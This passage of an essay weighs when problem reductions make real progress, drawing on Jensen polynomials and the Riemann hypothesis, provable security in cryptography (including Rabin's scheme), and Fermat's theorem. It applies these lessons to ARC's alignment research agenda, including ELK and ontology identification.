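Partial results about an equivalent statement can also make a proof seem closer than it is. In 1927 George Pólya proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when every polynomial in an infinite family, the Jensen polynomials, has only real roots. Each polynomial has a degree and a second index called the shift. Griffin, Ono and colleagues proved in *Jensen polynomials for the Riemann zeta function and other sequences* (2019) that, for each degree, all but finitely many of the polynomials have only real roots.

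*Jensen polynomials are not a viable route to proving the Riemann Hypothesis* (Farmer, 2020) explains why the result on these polynomials is no evidence that the zeta function obeys the hypothesis. Raising the shift amounts to differentiating the function repeatedly, which pushes the zeros of a large class of functions onto a line, wherever they started. This also happens to functions that violate their own version of the hypothesis.

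Farmer also tested the polynomials with no shift. He took the cosine function, whose zeros are all real, and moved four of them off the real line, close to the origin. This makes the hypothesis false for the altered function. Its Jensen polynomials still had only real roots up to degree 118, while the Taylor polynomial, a much simpler approximation, revealed the fault by degree 20. When the fault was further out, the Jensen polynomials had only real roots up to degree 4,242, and the Taylor polynomial revealed the fault by degree 175. Farmer compared the method to a scenic route that diverts a traveller from the destination.

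On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written for the proof-checking program Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. ARC's presumption that the signs in its prime-factor example cancel, unproved when ARC wrote about it, therefore has much firmer support. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is too early to say whether any of the listed equivalences helped, but for most of 167 years mathematicians could add to the list without being able to tell whether they were getting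 closer to a proof.

### What a security proof shows

Cryptographers use reductions in the opposite direction, in an approach they call provable security. They usually cannot prove outright that a code is unbreakable, so they prove that anyone who broke it could also solve a problem that seems too hard to solve in practice, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number.

A scheme that Michael Rabin proposed in 1979 shows how it works. The recipient multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product, N. To send a message in the form of a number, the sender squares it, divides by N and transmits the remainder. An eavesdropper who wants to read the message has to find a number whose square leaves that remainder. Suppose she has a machine that can do this, and N is 77. She can use the machine to factor N:

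1. She picks a number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
2. She gives the machine 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the machine has no way to tell which one she picked.
3. If it returns 45, she subtracts 10 and gets 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. If it returns 32, she gets 22, which shares the factor 11.
4. If it returns 10 or 67, she learns nothing and tries again with another number.

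On average she needs two attempts. So if factoring N is infeasible, such a machine cannot exist.

But the same steps describe an attack. If an attacker can get the recipient to decrypt chosen numbers and reveal the results, the recipient takes the place of the machine in the proof, and the attacker can soon factor N. The proof is still correct, because it covers only attackers who intercept messages and cannot request decryptions.

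Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised provable security for years on grounds like these. *Another look at "provable security"* (2007) argued that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. For some results they found convincing intuitive reasons to reject the conclusion the "proof" suggested, though for others the formal result agreed with common sense. Their later overview, *Critical perspectives on provable security*, lists protocol descriptions that leave too much out and definitions that fail to cover side channels (leaks through, for example, how long a device takes to compute).

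The overhead of the reduction matters too. Suppose the best known way to factor N takes 2¹¹² steps, and the proof turns any attack into a factoring method that takes 2⁴⁰ times as long. An attack of 2⁸⁰ steps then yields a factoring method of 2¹²⁰ steps, which is slower than the best known method, so the proof does not rule out the attack. It rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁷² steps. Christiano raises the same kind of concern when he distinguishes an overhead of 1.01 times from one of 101 times.

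Cryptographers who rely on these proofs can answer that the proofs show where to look when something fails. If somebody breaks a scheme that has a correct proof, the security definition left out a kind of attack, the product differs from the scheme, or somebody has solved the hard problem. In response to attacks like the one on Rabin's scheme, cryptographers adopted a stronger definition that lets the attacker request decryptions. The proofs also let many schemes rest on a few problems, which experts can then study intensively. Confidence that those problems are hard is informal. Financial Cryptography's *Hubristic Cryptography* (2004), a blog post on the dispute, quotes a textbook's "fundamental tenet" that a problem many clever people have failed to solve will probably stay unsolved for a while.

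This is a fair defence of the proofs as a way to organise research, but Koblitz and Menezes are right that a user who sees the word "provable" may expect much more than a conditional statement about one kind of attacker.

### What separated the useful reductions from restatements

All three precedents rest on proved links, so a proof alone does not make a reduction useful. Pólya's equivalence is as rigorous as Ribet's theorem and stronger in one respect, because it runs both ways. A proved link guarantees that a solution to the new problem will carry over to the original, but it does not make finding that solution more likely.

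Ribet's theorem was useful because it moved the question to a field whose methods could make progress on it. To test a restatement for this, Farmer's treatment of Jensen polynomials suggests checking whether a partial result would also hold in a case where the original claim is false. If it would, the restatement may have lost the information that decides the original claim. A similar concern applies to ARC's theorem about random networks, which may hold only because such networks have learned nothing, so ARC needs to extend it through training.

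A reduction is also more useful if the new problem is worth solving for its own sake. Modularity mattered to number theorists apart from Fermat's Last Theorem, and many cryptographic schemes rely on factoring being hard. ARC's matching sampling principle does fairly well by this standard, because anyone can test an estimator against sampling without accepting the rest of the plan, and accurate estimates of rare failures would be useful anyway. Ontology identification does worse, because experimenters have mostly had to leave out the mismatch between human and AI concepts, though interpretability researchers face the same problem.

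A reduction can be progress even if the new problem is not smaller. Modularity was a claim about every elliptic curve and looked less approachable than Fermat's equation. Alignment researchers usually present a narrower problem as progress because it is narrower, but the history of Fermat's theorem gives little support for that reasoning.

### Where the comparison with alignment breaks down

Most reductions in alignment are at the stage Frey's was at before Serre and Ribet. Someone has given a good argument that two problems are connected, but the argument has gaps. Serre and Ribet could close Frey's gap because modular forms and elliptic curves already had exact definitions. "Align" and "know" have no exact definitions, so the proved steps are mostly in work on debate, such as the prover-estimator protocol.

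The lack of exact statements also makes the work harder for outsiders to check. Strangers could verify Alpöge's proof within a day partly because Lean's mathematics library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched that statement, and several programs checked the proof. An outsider who wants to check whether ELK captures much of alignment has to weigh the arguments, and may reasonably disagree with ARC about how strong they are.

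Cryptography is a poor model for ARC's main hope, because cryptographers want their hard problems to stay unsolved, while ARC wants to solve its own. It is a better model for the other outcome Christiano describes, a demonstration that no method can work. Barnes and Christiano used factoring in roughly this way in their example of an obfuscated argument. ARC has no comparable result for ELK as a whole.

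Several of the alignment steps also go from a problem to a special case, and such steps have a mixed record in mathematics. Wiles told NOVA that mathematicians would not be satisfied with knowing that Fermat's equation has no solutions up to four million or four billion. Such results can accumulate forever without becoming a proof. By contrast, the semistable case of modularity did lead to the general one, and by 2001 four mathematicians, including Taylor, had extended Wiles's method to all elliptic curves with rational coefficients. In the 1940s André Weil proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. This inspired a great deal of new mathematics, but in the roughly eighty years since, nobody has extended his argument to the ordinary whole numbers.

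ARC hopes ontology identification will be like the semistable case, with a method that extends to the general problem. Even with exact definitions, mathematicians could not tell beforehand which of their special cases would extend this way. But once they had found the extension, they could prove a general theorem, whereas alignment researchers would first have to work out what such a theorem should say.
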